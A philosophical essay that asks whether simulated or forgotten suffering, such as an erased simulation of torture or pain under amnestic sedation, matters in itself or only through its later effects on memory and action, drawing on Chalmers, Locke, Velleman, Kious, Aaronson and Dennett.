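# Whether Simulated Suffering Matters Only Through Its Effects on the Real World

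## What does it mean to say that simulated suffering matters because of its effects?

The ethics of simulated suffering concerns what people owe to anyone who feels pain or distress inside a computer simulation. One dispute is whether such suffering is bad if it leaves no trace, as when a computer simulates a human being who is tortured for an hour and the program then deletes the run. Nobody watches the run or reads the result, and the outside world goes on just as it would have if the machine had stayed off.

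The claim that suffering matters because of its effects means that its importance depends on how it changes what people later remember and do. On this view, an hour of agony that changes nothing matters little or not at all. On the rival view, the hour is bad while it lasts, whatever comes afterwards. Remarks in line with the first view appear mostly in passing, from people who don't belong to a common school of thought. In the LessWrong thread *Does it matter if you don't remember?*, one commenter asks in what meaningful way they could have experienced something they cannot remember. In Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture*, a patient quotes a doctor as saying of pain under sedation that if you don't remember it, "it didn't happen."

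Saying that simulated suffering matters because of its effects could mean that nobody felt anything, that somebody felt something but it did not count, or that only effects ever count. A person can hold one of these views while rejecting the others.

### The terms

A simulated experience is either a real person's experience of a simulated setting or the experience, if there is one, of a mind that is itself simulated. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, a book extract in Nautilus, the philosopher David Chalmers calls the first kind of subject a biosim and the second a pure sim. A biosim is a biological being outside the simulation and connected to it, like Neo in *The Matrix* or a brain in a vat. A pure sim exists wholly inside the simulation, as the tortured person in the opening case does. Nobody seriously doubts that a biosim can feel pain, and the experience may leave lasting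 changes in its brain. For a pure sim, both the pain and the lasting changes are uncertain, because it may feel nothing and deletion can remove everything its mind consisted of.

Something has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's own sake, "regardless of the consequences for other beings". Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast this with a person's wheelchair, which may matter morally because the person needs it to flourish, but only derivatively. According to *Moral Status*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, a being has moral status if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations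 rest on its interests.

Moral weight is how much an experience or interest counts compared with others. It can vary while moral status stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rabbit and an adult human. Someone who thinks death is far worse for the human than for the rabbit has a stronger reason to save the human, even if the two have the same moral status. Anyone who discounts the deleted hour therefore needs to say what they are discounting, which might be the simulated person's moral status or only the weight of that hour.

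The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* defines instrumental value as the value a thing has by virtue of its effects on other things. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* distinguishes final value from value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Badness can be final or instrumental too. A toothache is bad in itself and also because it spoils the afternoon's work.

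Downstream effects are the changes that an experience causes outside the simulation, especially in later memories and decisions. They are easy to confuse with the consequences of an act. In another remark in *Does it matter if you don't remember?*, the commenter confuses the two when asking how a consequentialist can assess something that has no consequence. The hour of pain is itself a consequence of the torture, because it would not have occurred if nobody had started the program. The pain has no further consequences, but a classical utilitarian counts its intensity and duration directly, whatever it leads to. So a person can hold that only consequences matter and still think the deleted hour terrible.

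### Three views as formulas

Let *e* be the badness of the experience while it lasts, *f* the badness of its downstream effects, and *r* its causal reach, that is, how far those effects extend into the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three views then give three totals for the badness of an episode:

- Experience-based view: *e* + *f*
- Effects-required view: *r* × *e* + *f*
- Effects-only view: *f*

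On the experience-based view, suffering counts in full as long as somebody feels it, and its effects are further goods or harms. On the effects-required view, suffering still counts for its own sake, but only if it has downstream effects. Multiplying by *r* makes this a matter of degree. One could instead count *e* in full whenever there is any downstream effect, and the two versions agree when *r* is exactly 0 or 1. On the effects-only view, suffering is bad only instrumentally.

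*r* and *f* measure different things, since an experience can reach far without doing harm. One commenter in *Does it matter if you don't remember?* speculates that having been through serious pain could dampen everyday pains by comparison. If so, *f* can be negative. Suppose a torture with *e* = 100 is fully remembered (*r* = 1) and leaves the victim slightly hardier and otherwise unharmed (*f* = −10). The experience-based and effects-required totals are both 90, but the effects-only total is −10, which makes the torture a small benefit.

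If simulated suffering matters because of its effects, some of those effects must be bad in themselves, not only because of what they cause in turn. A nightmare, for example, is presumably bad apart from anything it causes. The effects-only view holds that the effects that are bad in themselves occur outside the simulation.

The following three cases start with *e* = 100 and *f* = 20. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their pattern matters.

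*Remembered suffering.* A biosim spends an hour in a simulated torture chamber, comes out, remembers all of it and sleeps badly for months.

*Erased suffering.* This is the opening case. For *f* to be exactly zero, the run must leave nothing behind, not even a programmer's memory of starting it. We therefore assume the run is an automatic job that nobody remembers scheduling.

A technician implants in someone a false memory of being tortured for an hour. The torture never happened, but the person sleeps badly for months.

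| Case | *e* | *f* | *r* | Experience-based | Effects-required | Effects-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered suffering | 100 | 20 | 1 | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Erased suffering | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Implanted memory | 0 | 20 | makes no difference | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For remembered suffering, the effects-only view gives a total one sixth as large as the other two views do. The experience-based and effects-required views give the same total, so we can't distinguish them using remembered suffering, which is nearly all the suffering people ordinarily discuss. Erased suffering separates the experience-based view from the other two. Someone who thinks the deleted hour doesn't matter may hold either the effects-only or the effects-required view, and we have to ask about remembered torture as well to find out which.

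All three views give the same figure for the implanted memory, which confirms that they all count effects and give them the same weight. Oddly, though, the effects-only figure is 20 both here and in the first row. On that view, torturing a person is exactly as bad as making the person falsely remember torture, if the aftermath is the same. A commenter in *Does it matter if you don't remember?* raises the pleasant counterpart, an uploaded human who has set herself the goal of a perfect score in some game. Would a friendly AI do her a favour by altering her memory so that she believes she has already achieved it?

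The views also lead to different choices. The person who started that thread asks whether one should prefer medium pain that one will remember or extreme pain followed by memory erasure. Suppose the medium pain has *e* = 40, *f* = 20 and *r* = 1, and the extreme pain is the erased case from the table. On the experience-based view, the totals are 60 for the remembered pain and 100 for the erased pain, so one should choose the medium pain. The totals are 60 and 0 on the effects-required view and 20 and 0 on the effects-only view, so on both one should choose the extreme pain with erasure. The commenters who answered were divided. One chose the medium pain, partly because they believed that restoring a saved copy of a person kills whoever had developed since the copy was made. Another, thinking of childbirth, preferred extreme pain that she would forget, because the later decision to have a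 second child would then take less willpower.

### Chalmers on simulated torture

*Reality+* (Chalmers 2022) gives the clearest statement of the experience-based view for simulated minds. Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how human beings react under torture, so it creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and subjects them to simulated torture. He writes that whether this is acceptable depends on the mental life of the simulated beings, and he does not ask what the agency does with its findings. He calls the torture "morally horrific" if they are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they experience nothing.

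This verdict rests on a claim about moral status, which Chalmers thinks comes from consciousness. He argues for this mainly with a trolley problem involving zombies, beings as close as possible to humans but without any inner life. A runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five zombies. When Chalmers polled people, most chose to kill the zombies. His own intuition wavers when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. Still, he concludes that if consciousness is all that matters for moral status, and if a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the original, then simulated humans have the same moral status as ordinary ones. It would then be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human.

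The zombie case supports the experience-based view less than one might expect. It shows that many people care whether anyone is conscious, which is evidence against the effects-only view, especially since Chalmers sets aside any use the zombies might have. But the human on the track is an ordinary person with an ordinary place in the world, so *r* is high, and a defender of the effects-required view would save the human too.

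A shorter passage in *Reality+* bears more directly on the disagreement over *r*. Chalmers considers the suggestions that simulated people count for less because they are not in the top-level universe, or because their simulations are brief. He finds both "somewhat implausible", and tests them by supposing that we are in a simulation and asking whether it would be all right for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them. He does not apply this test to causal reach, but it is easy to do so. If our world were a simulation that nobody in the top-level world ever looked at, then on the effects-required view, with reach measured in that top-level world, no pain in human history would have mattered. A defender can reply that reach should be measured in whatever world the sufferer inhabits, but would then have to accept that a simulated person's pain has causal reach when it affects other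 simulated people.

Chalmers comes close to addressing *r* directly in a later paper, *Sentience and Moral Status*, where he discusses what he calls philosophical Vulcans, conscious beings that feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. The philosopher Declan Smithies had suggested that people who think it wrong to kill a Vulcan may be confusing moral status with moral significance, which a being can have merely through its effects on others. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death has no consequences for any other being with moral status, killing it would still be "just about as bad". This rules out one source of *f*, the effects on others. The argument does not fully cover the deleted hour, because a death also takes away the victim's own future, whereas what is bad about the deleted hour is the pain. Extending it to that case requires a further premise, that suffering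 makes a conscious life worse while the suffering lasts. Chalmers accepts this premise in both works, and few people would dispute it.

Chalmers's full view includes more than *e* + *f*. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), he describes a person who wants a monogamous relationship, has an unfaithful partner, and dies happy without ever finding out. Chalmers thinks this life went worse than it would have with a faithful partner. If he is right, some harms are neither felt nor remembered, and a complete account would need a third term for them. Suffering is felt, so the comparison of the three views can leave that term out.

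### The assumption that there is an experience

All of this assumes that *e* is greater than zero for a simulated mind, which some philosophers deny. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a pure sim. According to Butlin and Lappas, he thinks aspects of conscious experience may depend on large, diffuse patterns of electrical activity, which in turn depend on the brain's chemical makeup.

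Chalmers defends the other side with a thought experiment in Nautilus' *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, in which a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that duplicate their function. He argues that consciousness seems unlikely to fade along the way or vanish at a particular chip, so it is probably still there at the end, in something akin to a simulation of the original brain. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) objects to the passages in which Chalmers supposes a perfect simulation of every neuron and every interaction between neurons. Chalmers replies that the simulation only has to be humanlike, and that brains are noisy and so cannot rely on infinitely precise timing themselves.

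John Searle's hurricane argument does not settle whether a simulated brain would have experiences. Searle observed that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, and inferred that a simulated brain would experience nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares the hurricane with a simulated calculator, which really does add. Whether a simulation of a thing is another instance of it depends on whether the thing consists in its material or its organisation, and the two sides disagree about which is true of consciousness.

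Philosophers also disagree about whether moral status requires experience. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle be a person if it had the two capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls required of citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They doubt that a system lasting only a few minutes could qualify, because a person exercises these capacities over a complete life. An hour-long run might fail for the same reason. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists desire without consciousness as another possible basis for moral standing. These proposals would give some simulated beings a claim on others even where *e* is zero, but they don't affect how much an hour of pain counts once somebody feels it.

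The question is therefore whether a simulated mind's suffering, if there is any, counts apart from its effects. Someone who dismisses the deleted hour because nobody was there to feel it has not yet taken a side, because they have set *e* to zero, and all three views then give the same total, *f*. Someone who is unsure whether anybody was there does have a reason to care which view is right. If the simulated person has a one-in-ten chance of being conscious, the expected badness of the deleted hour is 10 on the experience-based view and 0 on the other two.

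Anyone who cannot grant the condition can replace the simulated person with a biosim, a real human being in a simulated setting. The person suffers for an hour, and then a machine restores the brain to its earlier state, down to the last synapse. Ordinary forgetting would not be enough, because agony that a person cannot recall may still have changed the brain. A commenter in *Does it matter if you don't remember?* makes this point about surgery and distinguishes it from "being rebooted to a save-state". After such a restoration, *r* and *f* are both zero, nobody can doubt that there was an experience, and the totals are again 100, 0 and 0.

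## Why might memory and later action be what makes suffering matter?

To say that the erased hour has no moral weight is to accept that a person felt an hour of agony and that it didn't matter, which needs an argument. The literature contains material for at least four such arguments, though most of it comes from writers working on other problems, such as what pleasure requires, what makes someone the same person over time, and what doctors should treat. Only a few of these writers, all forum commenters, were defending the effects-only or effects-required view.

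### Pain without consequences

The shortest argument comes from the online thread on forgotten pain, where a commenter could not see how a consequentialist would assess something that has no consequence. Written out, it has two premises:

1. A consequentialist judges an act only by its consequences.
2. Torturing someone and then erasing every trace has no consequences.
3. So a consequentialist has no grounds for objecting to it.

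The pain is a consequence of the torture, so premise 2 is true only if "consequences" means effects that remain after the hour ends. Under that definition, premise 1 describes hardly any consequentialists.

The same commenter had another argument that does not depend on that word. After a perfect erasure, the commenter argued, someone who was tortured for a hundred years has no more experience of it than someone who was not, so nothing distinguishes a world in which the torture happened from one in which it didn't. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart afterwards, but the victim could during the hundred years. Concluding that the difference doesn't matter requires assuming that only later evidence counts, which is the point in dispute. The commenter did not hold to that conclusion and conceded that erased torture would be a terrible thing to do to someone.

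Other contributors appealed to the purpose of moral judgement. People judge outcomes in order to decide what to do, and nobody can change the past. One contributor therefore said that a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is) need not cover the past at all. If that is right, nobody deciding what to do today needs to consider last year's erased torture. But someone deciding whether to start the program tomorrow can still prevent that hour of torture, and so has no excuse for ignoring it. The argument also doesn't depend on memory, because nobody can change last year's remembered toothache any more than last year's erased torture.

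One commenter in the thread also gave a good counterexample to the idea that pain matters only if someone remembers it. The commenter compared torturing a person to death with putting them in a coma for the same length of time and then killing them. Death erases memories as thoroughly as any drug, so neither victim remembers anything afterwards. Suppose that nobody else, including the killer, remembers which of the two happened. Leaving aside the death itself, which is equally bad in both cases, the torture has *e* = 100 and *f* = 0, and the coma has *e* = 0 and *f* = 0. On the effects-only view they are equally bad, which is very hard to believe.

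A defender of the effects-required view might argue that each minute of torture changes the next, because the victim remembers what has just happened and dreads more of it, and that these changes count as effects of the pain because they occur in a real brain. But each minute also changed the next for the biosim, before the machine restored its brain and undid the whole hour. The defender must therefore either count the erased hour or require effects that outlast the whole episode. If they require lasting effects, the suffering of someone tortured to death again counts for nothing.

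Another commenter argued that if only what people remember matters, nothing matters, because everyone dies and then remembers nothing. But a pain can shape forty years of someone's life before that person dies, and the effects-required view doesn't require effects to last for ever. The sceptic about erased pain did come close to requiring permanent effects, however. When asked whether anything people have done would have consequences if humanity died out and no aliens ever found the remains, the sceptic said no, except for as long as somebody is there to experience them.

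A wager from the same thread is a harder case. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices, offers someone an enormous sum of money. It then explains that it predicted earlier that day whether the person would accept. If it predicted yes, it tortured the person for what felt like a hundred years and then erased the memory. Otherwise, it did nothing. Should the person take the money?

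Some commenters would accept money for torture they don't remember. One would take an unlimited sum, because of the good it could buy, but would refuse a million dollars. Another would accept because the torture, if it happened, is over, and the choice now affects only whether they get the money. This second commenter also cared about future pain they would later forget, since they would still have to live through it. Neither answer is evidence for the effects-only view, because the first commenter puts a very high price on the torture and the second thinks it is too late to prevent. Derek Parfit's example of a forgotten operation illustrates that most people mind future pain more than past pain, and that preference alone could lead them to accept.

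It may not be too late to prevent the torture, though. The wager resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it has predicted that the player will take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, would take only the closed box. He reasons that a reliable predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the player. The player therefore can't rule out being that copy, and if they are, their decision causally affects what the predictor does. Aaronson does not discuss Omega's offer, but his reasoning also applies to it. The person considering the offer might be the copy whose answer Omega is waiting for, in which case the torture has not started and saying no prevents it.

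A deal described on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, avoids these complications. A person agrees to an hour of extreme agony, after which the torturer gives them a drug that makes them forget it, and they receive $10,000. The philosopher who describes the deal thinks that if we are reluctant to take it, we accept that unremembered pain is still pain. But people may also be reluctant because they doubt that the drug works or dread the hour beforehand, and dread counts even on the effects-only view. The lowest payment a person would accept is a better test. Suppose the drug certainly works and the torturer starts at once. Someone who held the effects-only or the effects-required view should then accept for one dollar, plus whatever an hour of their time is worth.

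### The person who remembers

Older arguments connect memory with the self. In Plato's *Philebus* (Perseus Digital Library's English translation), Protarchus says that he would gladly spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and need nothing else. Socrates replies that without mind, memory, knowledge and true opinion, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself, would not remember it afterward, and could not work out that he would enjoy himself later, so he would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

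If pleasures without memory aren't worth having, perhaps pains without memory aren't worth avoiding. But Socrates takes away much more than the machine does. O'Reilly, in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures*, argues that the passage is about what it takes to enjoy a pleasure at all. (She thinks the animal Plato names is more likely a jellyfish.) On her reading, a creature without memory can't form beliefs about its present state, and without such beliefs it can't plan for later pleasures. Its body still undergoes a process that would normally please a living thing, but the creature can't register it as pleasant.

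The torture victim, by contrast, remembers the previous minute, knows that she is in pain and expects more of it, and she loses the record only when the hour is over. She has the self-awareness that O'Reilly thinks the jellyfish lacks, and she has it when it affects what she feels. The *Philebus* may be relevant to very simple simulated minds, which might process signals of damage without registering them as pain, but in their case the doubt is whether *e* is above zero. Socrates also doesn't treat memory as the only thing of value. He goes on to describe a life of perfect memory and knowledge without pleasure or pain, and Protarchus finds that just as undesirable.

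John Locke came closer to the argument that a defender of the effects view needs. In *Of Ideas in general, and their Original*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Locke 1975, edited by Peter Nidditch), he attacks the doctrine that the soul never stops thinking, even in dreamless sleep. Suppose that Socrates' soul has pleasures and pains of its own while he sleeps, and that Socrates awake knows nothing of them. Locke argues that Socrates asleep and Socrates awake are then two persons, and that the waking one has no more concern for the sleeper's happiness or misery than for that of a man in the Indies whom he doesn't know. In a variant, Castor and Pollux share a soul that thinks in one body while the other sleeps, and one of them might be very happy while the other is very miserable. Later in the book, Locke makes the general claim that a person's identity reaches back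 as far as their consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts.

Leibniz describes a similar case in his *Discourse on Metaphysics*, in which a man could become King of China at once if he forgot everything he had been. Leibniz thought that for practical purposes this would be the same as destroying the man and creating a king in his place, so the man would have no reason to want it.

From these materials one could build the following argument:

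1. A past experience belongs to a person only if the person can remember it.
2. After the erasure, nobody can remember the hour of pain.
3. So the pain belongs to nobody who exists after the erasure.
4. Suffering that belongs to nobody who exists afterwards does not matter.
5. So the erased pain does not matter.

Locke and Leibniz give some support to the claim that the pain is not the later person's, but none to the claim that it therefore doesn't matter. The comparison with the man in the Indies makes sense only if that man really is happy or miserable. His misery isn't Socrates' misery, but nobody would infer from Socrates' ignorance of it that it does no harm. One commenter in the thread on forgotten pain made a similar point, writing that pain you don't remember might as well have happened to somebody else, and that they didn't want other people to feel pain either.

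Accepting the Lockean part of the argument makes the deal for $10,000 look worse, because the money goes to a person who never suffered, while the one who suffered gets nothing and ceases to exist when the hour ends. Another commenter thought that knowing this during Omega's torture would add to the torment.

The memory test also creates a problem for someone deciding beforehand whether to sign up. During the hour, the victim remembers her earlier life, so by that test she is the person who signed up. The restored person remembers that life too, so she is also the person who signed up. But she doesn't remember the hour, so the test implies that she isn't the victim. These three claims can't all be true if identity is transitive, and Thomas Reid raised a similar difficulty for Locke in the eighteenth century. However one repairs the test, the person signing up has the same link of memory to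 the victim as to the restored person who collects the money. If that link gives her a reason to look forward to the money, it also gives her a reason to fear the hour.

Another passage in Locke sounds more like the effects-only view. He writes that to think often and retain nothing is "a very useless sort of thinking", and that a soul that did so would be no better than a mirror, which receives images and keeps none. He adds that a wise Creator would hardly have given people such an admirable faculty and then let it go to waste for a quarter of their lives. This is a reason to doubt that people have such thoughts every night, but not a reason to think that an agonising one would not matter if it occurred, since pain can hurt even if it is useless.

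### The shape of a life

J. David Velleman's essay "Well-Being and Time" suggests another argument. Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. If two lives contain equally good and bad periods in a different order, most people would prefer the one that gets better. He explains this preference by how the periods are connected in the story of a life. For example, ten unhappy years of marriage contribute something if the couple learn from them and become happy together, but are wasted if the couple divorce and each happens to find happiness with someone else.

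Later events can change what an earlier misfortune means for a life. Someone might argue from this that what matters about a period of suffering is its place in the story of that life. On this view, an erased hour of suffering doesn't matter, because it leaves no trace and so has no place in the story.

Velleman would reject the starting point. He treats how well a person is doing at a given moment and how well their life is going as separate values, neither of which determines the other. The erased hour could leave the story unchanged and still be dreadful for the person living through it. On his account, a cow has good and bad moments even though it can't see its life as a story, and it would be strange to infer from that inability that nothing a farmer does can be bad for it. The argument is even weaker for a pure sim that exists only during the hour. An hour may look small beside a biosim's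 decades of other life, but a pure sim has no other life, except perhaps a past that she falsely remembers, so the torture is her whole story.

In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* (2025), the psychiatrist Brent Kious imagines stumbling into the kitchen at night and seeing a burglar in the living room. He feels fear, anger and indignation until he switches on the light and finds that the burglar is a shrub his wife has just bought. He asks whether the fear has made his life go less well and answers, "Not really." He argues more generally that much of the time feelings matter to us only while they are happening. Someone who holds the experience-based view can agree, because Kious grants that feelings matter during the experience, even though his example makes it tempting to judge an experience by its place in a whole life.

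The main topic of Kious's paper is a family of accounts on which suffering is a response to a threat to the person. The physician Eric Cassell defined suffering as severe distress at events that threaten a person's intactness, and he thought that it lasts until the threat has passed or the person is in some way whole again. Kious finds the idea of intactness murky and replaces it with whatever the person cares about, such as a job or a teenage son. An opponent of the experience-based view could use the account like this:

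1. Suffering is distress at a threat to something the person cares about.
2. Such distress matters only as a sign of the loss or the threat.
3. The victim of the erased hour loses nothing, because the machine restores everything.
4. So the distress of the erased hour does not matter.

Kious defends a weaker form of premise 2, which he calls the indicator theory. On this theory, distress has some weight of its own, but almost any other human good outweighs it, and it matters mainly as a sign that something else is at stake. To support this, he describes two patients who arrive at a hospital with identical heart attacks. One is terrified, the other is calm after years of meditation, and the hospital can treat only one at a time. Kious thinks the doctor should toss a coin. He thinks the same about two soldiers with identical toe injuries, one of whom is likely to have mild lifelong anxiety if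 he loses the toe.

These cases suggest that distress adds little to a claim for help when both people stand to lose the same important thing. In the erased hour there is nothing else to lose, and Kious allows distress to count on its own in such cases. In one very similar example of his, a man across the street uses an ultrasonic device to stimulate someone's amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, and overwhelms him with terror without deceiving him about anything. Kious calls the attack clearly wrong and says that the distress is evidently what makes it worse than using the device to relax someone. His theory covers only negative emotions, and he treats unpleasant sensations separately, so the theory doesn't show that the bodily pain of torture has little weight.

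One of Kious's remarks leans towards the effects-only view. He admits that severe anxiety might give the soldier the stronger claim, but severe anxiety normally interferes with how a person lives. If we try hard to imagine severe anxiety that makes no difference to what the soldier does, Kious says, its moral significance is "lessened". The experience-based view also implies this, since removing *f* from *e* + *f* lowers the total. The remark would favour the effects-only view only if the significance fell to zero, and Kious explicitly denies that distress has no moral weight.

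Letting integrity decide which suffering matters raises a further problem, because Cassell's conditions for suffering are demanding. Brady's *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025) quotes Tyler Tate, who reports that for Cassell a sufferer needs language, agency, a sense of time and a vision of the future, so infants cannot suffer. If only suffering of this kind mattered, a newborn's pain during surgery would not matter for its own sake.

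Brady defends experientialism, the thesis that suffering is always an experience. Cassell's account fits this thesis, because distress is something a person feels. Brady's opponents hold that a person can suffer without feeling anything. Jennifer Corns, for example, holds that suffering is significant disruption to a person's agency. On her view, a runner whose injury ends her running suffers even if she doesn't much care about running at the moment.

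Brady argues against objective accounts by pointing to suffering that does people good. On these accounts, suffering is whatever undermines some feature of a good life, such as agency or flourishing, so nothing that promotes that feature can be suffering. But pain keeps people's attention on an injury until they deal with it, and remorse moves them to make amends. Both are plainly suffering, and both can promote agency and flourishing, so Brady concludes that objective accounts are false. Corns can reply that hunger may disrupt one form of a person's agency while serving their agency overall. Brady objects that this reply switches to a different feature partway through the argument.

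Experientialism doesn't refute the effects-only view, because Brady is asking what suffering is, and someone can agree that the erased hour was suffering and still deny that it mattered. But his definition does rule out dismissing the hour by claiming that the victim didn't suffer. He takes suffering to be an unpleasant feeling together with a desire, at that moment, for the feeling not to be occurring. Both are present during the hour, and nothing the machine does later can change that. Corns's account gives the same result, because torture disrupts a person's agency while it lasts. Brady thinks some pain is good because it is the right response to bodily damage, but a biosim in a simulated torture chamber has an undamaged body, so its pain isn't good in that way.

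### Irreplaceable loss

Aaronson's 2013 paper contains a moral rule for simulated minds that does not depend on what they experience. The paper explores the conjecture that human brains, unlike computer programs, may be impossible to copy exactly, because an unknown quantum state cannot be duplicated. Aaronson imagines a critic asking whether it would then be acceptable to murder an emulated brain by deleting its file.

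Aaronson opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations or ideas, except possibly by their owner. The destruction is worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He says this is why it is wrong to murder, to hunt a species to extinction or to burn the Library of Alexandria. He thinks deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experiences. If other copies exist, deleting one is "at worst like property damage". He sees it as a great advantage that the rule doesn't refer directly to anyone's first-person experience, because nobody has to find out whether emulated brains are conscious in order to apply it.

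Aaronson is writing about deletion and doesn't discuss torture. But suppose someone took irreversible loss to be the only thing that can be wrong with how people treat an emulated brain. They could then argue:

1. Treating an emulated brain in some way is wrong only if it causes an irreversible loss.
2. Torturing a copy and then restoring it from backup causes no irreversible loss.
3. So torturing a copy and then restoring it from backup is not wrong.

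Premise 2 is not quite right, because the tortured copy acquires an hour of memories that the backup lacks, and restoring the backup destroys them. The rule therefore gives a reason to object to the erasure, though not to the torture itself. The torturer can avoid this objection by saving the traumatised copy to a disk. If the program is deterministic, saving the starting state and the inputs is enough, since anyone who wanted the memories back could run the hour again. The rule gives no reason to object to the second hour of agony this would cause, either.

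The obvious remedy, which Aaronson's rule allows, is to reject premise 1 and add a ban on cruelty. But a ban on cruelty for the copy's own sake has to refer to what the copy feels or might feel, so it raises the question about consciousness that the rule was meant to avoid.

Aaronson's conjecture about copying also affects the biosim whose brain a machine restores down to the last synapse. If he is right, nobody can make an exact backup of a human brain, so some difference might always remain after the hour, however small. (He says he is sceptical of the conjecture himself.) A defender of the effects-required view might then say that human suffering always has some effect, whereas a digital copy's suffering can have none. But the remaining difference might come only from the machine's limits, not from the victim's pain. Even if the pain did cause it, a few displaced particles that never alter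 a memory or a decision are unlikely to be what makes an hour of agony matter. Aaronson's later proposal, that irreversibility may be a condition of being conscious at all, would separate the two cases differently, by setting *e* to zero for the copy.

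## Does pain count if it is forgotten?

Doctors routinely use drugs that keep new memories from forming. This is a little like restoring a brain to the state it was in an hour ago, which no machine can do. A patient may groan while a doctor sets her broken arm and remember nothing about it by the evening. Nobody doubts that she can feel pain, and the groaning suggests that she felt some. If her pain mattered even though she forgot it, that seems to count against views on which suffering matters only through its effects. How strongly it counts depends on which effects of the pain remain despite the drug.

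### What an anaesthetic takes away

General anaesthesia has several components, which doctors can also produce separately. In *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, Salis and Brenna (2022) distinguish hypnosis, which makes a patient unconscious, from analgesia, which reduces pain, and amnesia, which stops an experience from becoming a lasting memory. If the surgeon needs the muscles still, the anaesthetist adds a drug that paralyses them.

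Salis and Brenna offer two reasons for giving an amnestic, a drug that blocks memory, to someone who feels nothing. Patients may want to forget the operating room as well as the pain, and the amnestic is a backup in case the other drugs fail. They also ask, conversely, why pain should be relieved if the patient will remember nothing.

For short procedures such as an endoscopy or setting a bone, doctors often use a drug that makes patients drowsy and forgetful but dulls pain only slightly. These patients can often wince or cry out, and soon afterwards they have no memory of it. Joel Marks, the patient in Philosophy Now, had a doctor who told him that unremembered pain didn't happen, but also that sedated people sometimes shout during the injection. Marks thought this sounded worse than no sedation, because he had braced himself mentally against the sting of his biopsy and a sedated person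 might be unable to do that. If he is right, a drug that brings *f* close to zero can make *e* larger.

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) takes this possibility to its extreme, starting from a real medical mistake. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain, for a general anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. The patients lay still during the operations and complained afterwards that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of them were infants and small children, until a doctor took curare himself in an elaborate test and confirmed their reports.

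Dennett then supposes that an anaesthetist mixes curare with an amnestic that takes effect some hours later and erases all memory of those hours. During the operation the patient is in agony but cannot show it. When she wakes she has no complaint, and she cannot tell from her own experience that she didn't have an ordinary anaesthetic. Dennett says that, by most of our intuitions, this mixture is not an acceptable substitute for anaesthesia, even if it is cheaper and safer. He found some people who would happily accept it, which he blamed on the influence of behaviourist philosophy.

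| | Awake | Feels pain | Can move | Remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful general anaesthesia with a paralysing drug | no | no | no | no |
| Local anaesthetic | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sedation for a short procedure | partly | sometimes | yes | usually not |
| Curare alone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dennett's mixture | yes | yes | no | no |

The rows for general anaesthesia and Dennett's mixture are the same for everything an onlooker could observe during the operation and everything the patient could report later. Someone who holds the effects-only view should therefore be indifferent between them, and should choose the mixture if it is cheaper or safer. The same goes for the effects-required view, unless the pain has effects that the amnestic doesn't prevent. For example, agony might strain the heart even if the patient forgets it, and Dennett's description doesn't rule this out.

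In the *Brainstorms* version of the essay, Dennett also asks how anyone knows that ordinary anaesthetics are not mixtures of this kind. Anaesthetists do combine paralysing and amnestic drugs, so a patient who lies still and later recalls nothing may have felt pain. Dennett answers that all general anaesthetics interfere with the reticular formation, a network that arouses the cortex, which is a reason to think that patients are unconscious whatever they later say. But he also quotes a prominent anaesthesiologist, who said that doctors sometimes gave scopolamine, an amnestic, "to get us off the hook" when they suspected that a patient had been awake.

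### How often patients wake and forget

Estimates of how many patients wake during surgery and remember it differ widely. Shepherd, in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, puts the rate at one or two per thousand general anaesthetics, which would mean about 31,500 cases a year in North America. He adds that lost and doubtful cases might double or triple that number. *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* found only two certain cases among 21,099 cancer patients, or about one in 10,550. Different methods probably explain part of the gap, since researchers who question every patient after surgery find cases that never reach the hospital's records.

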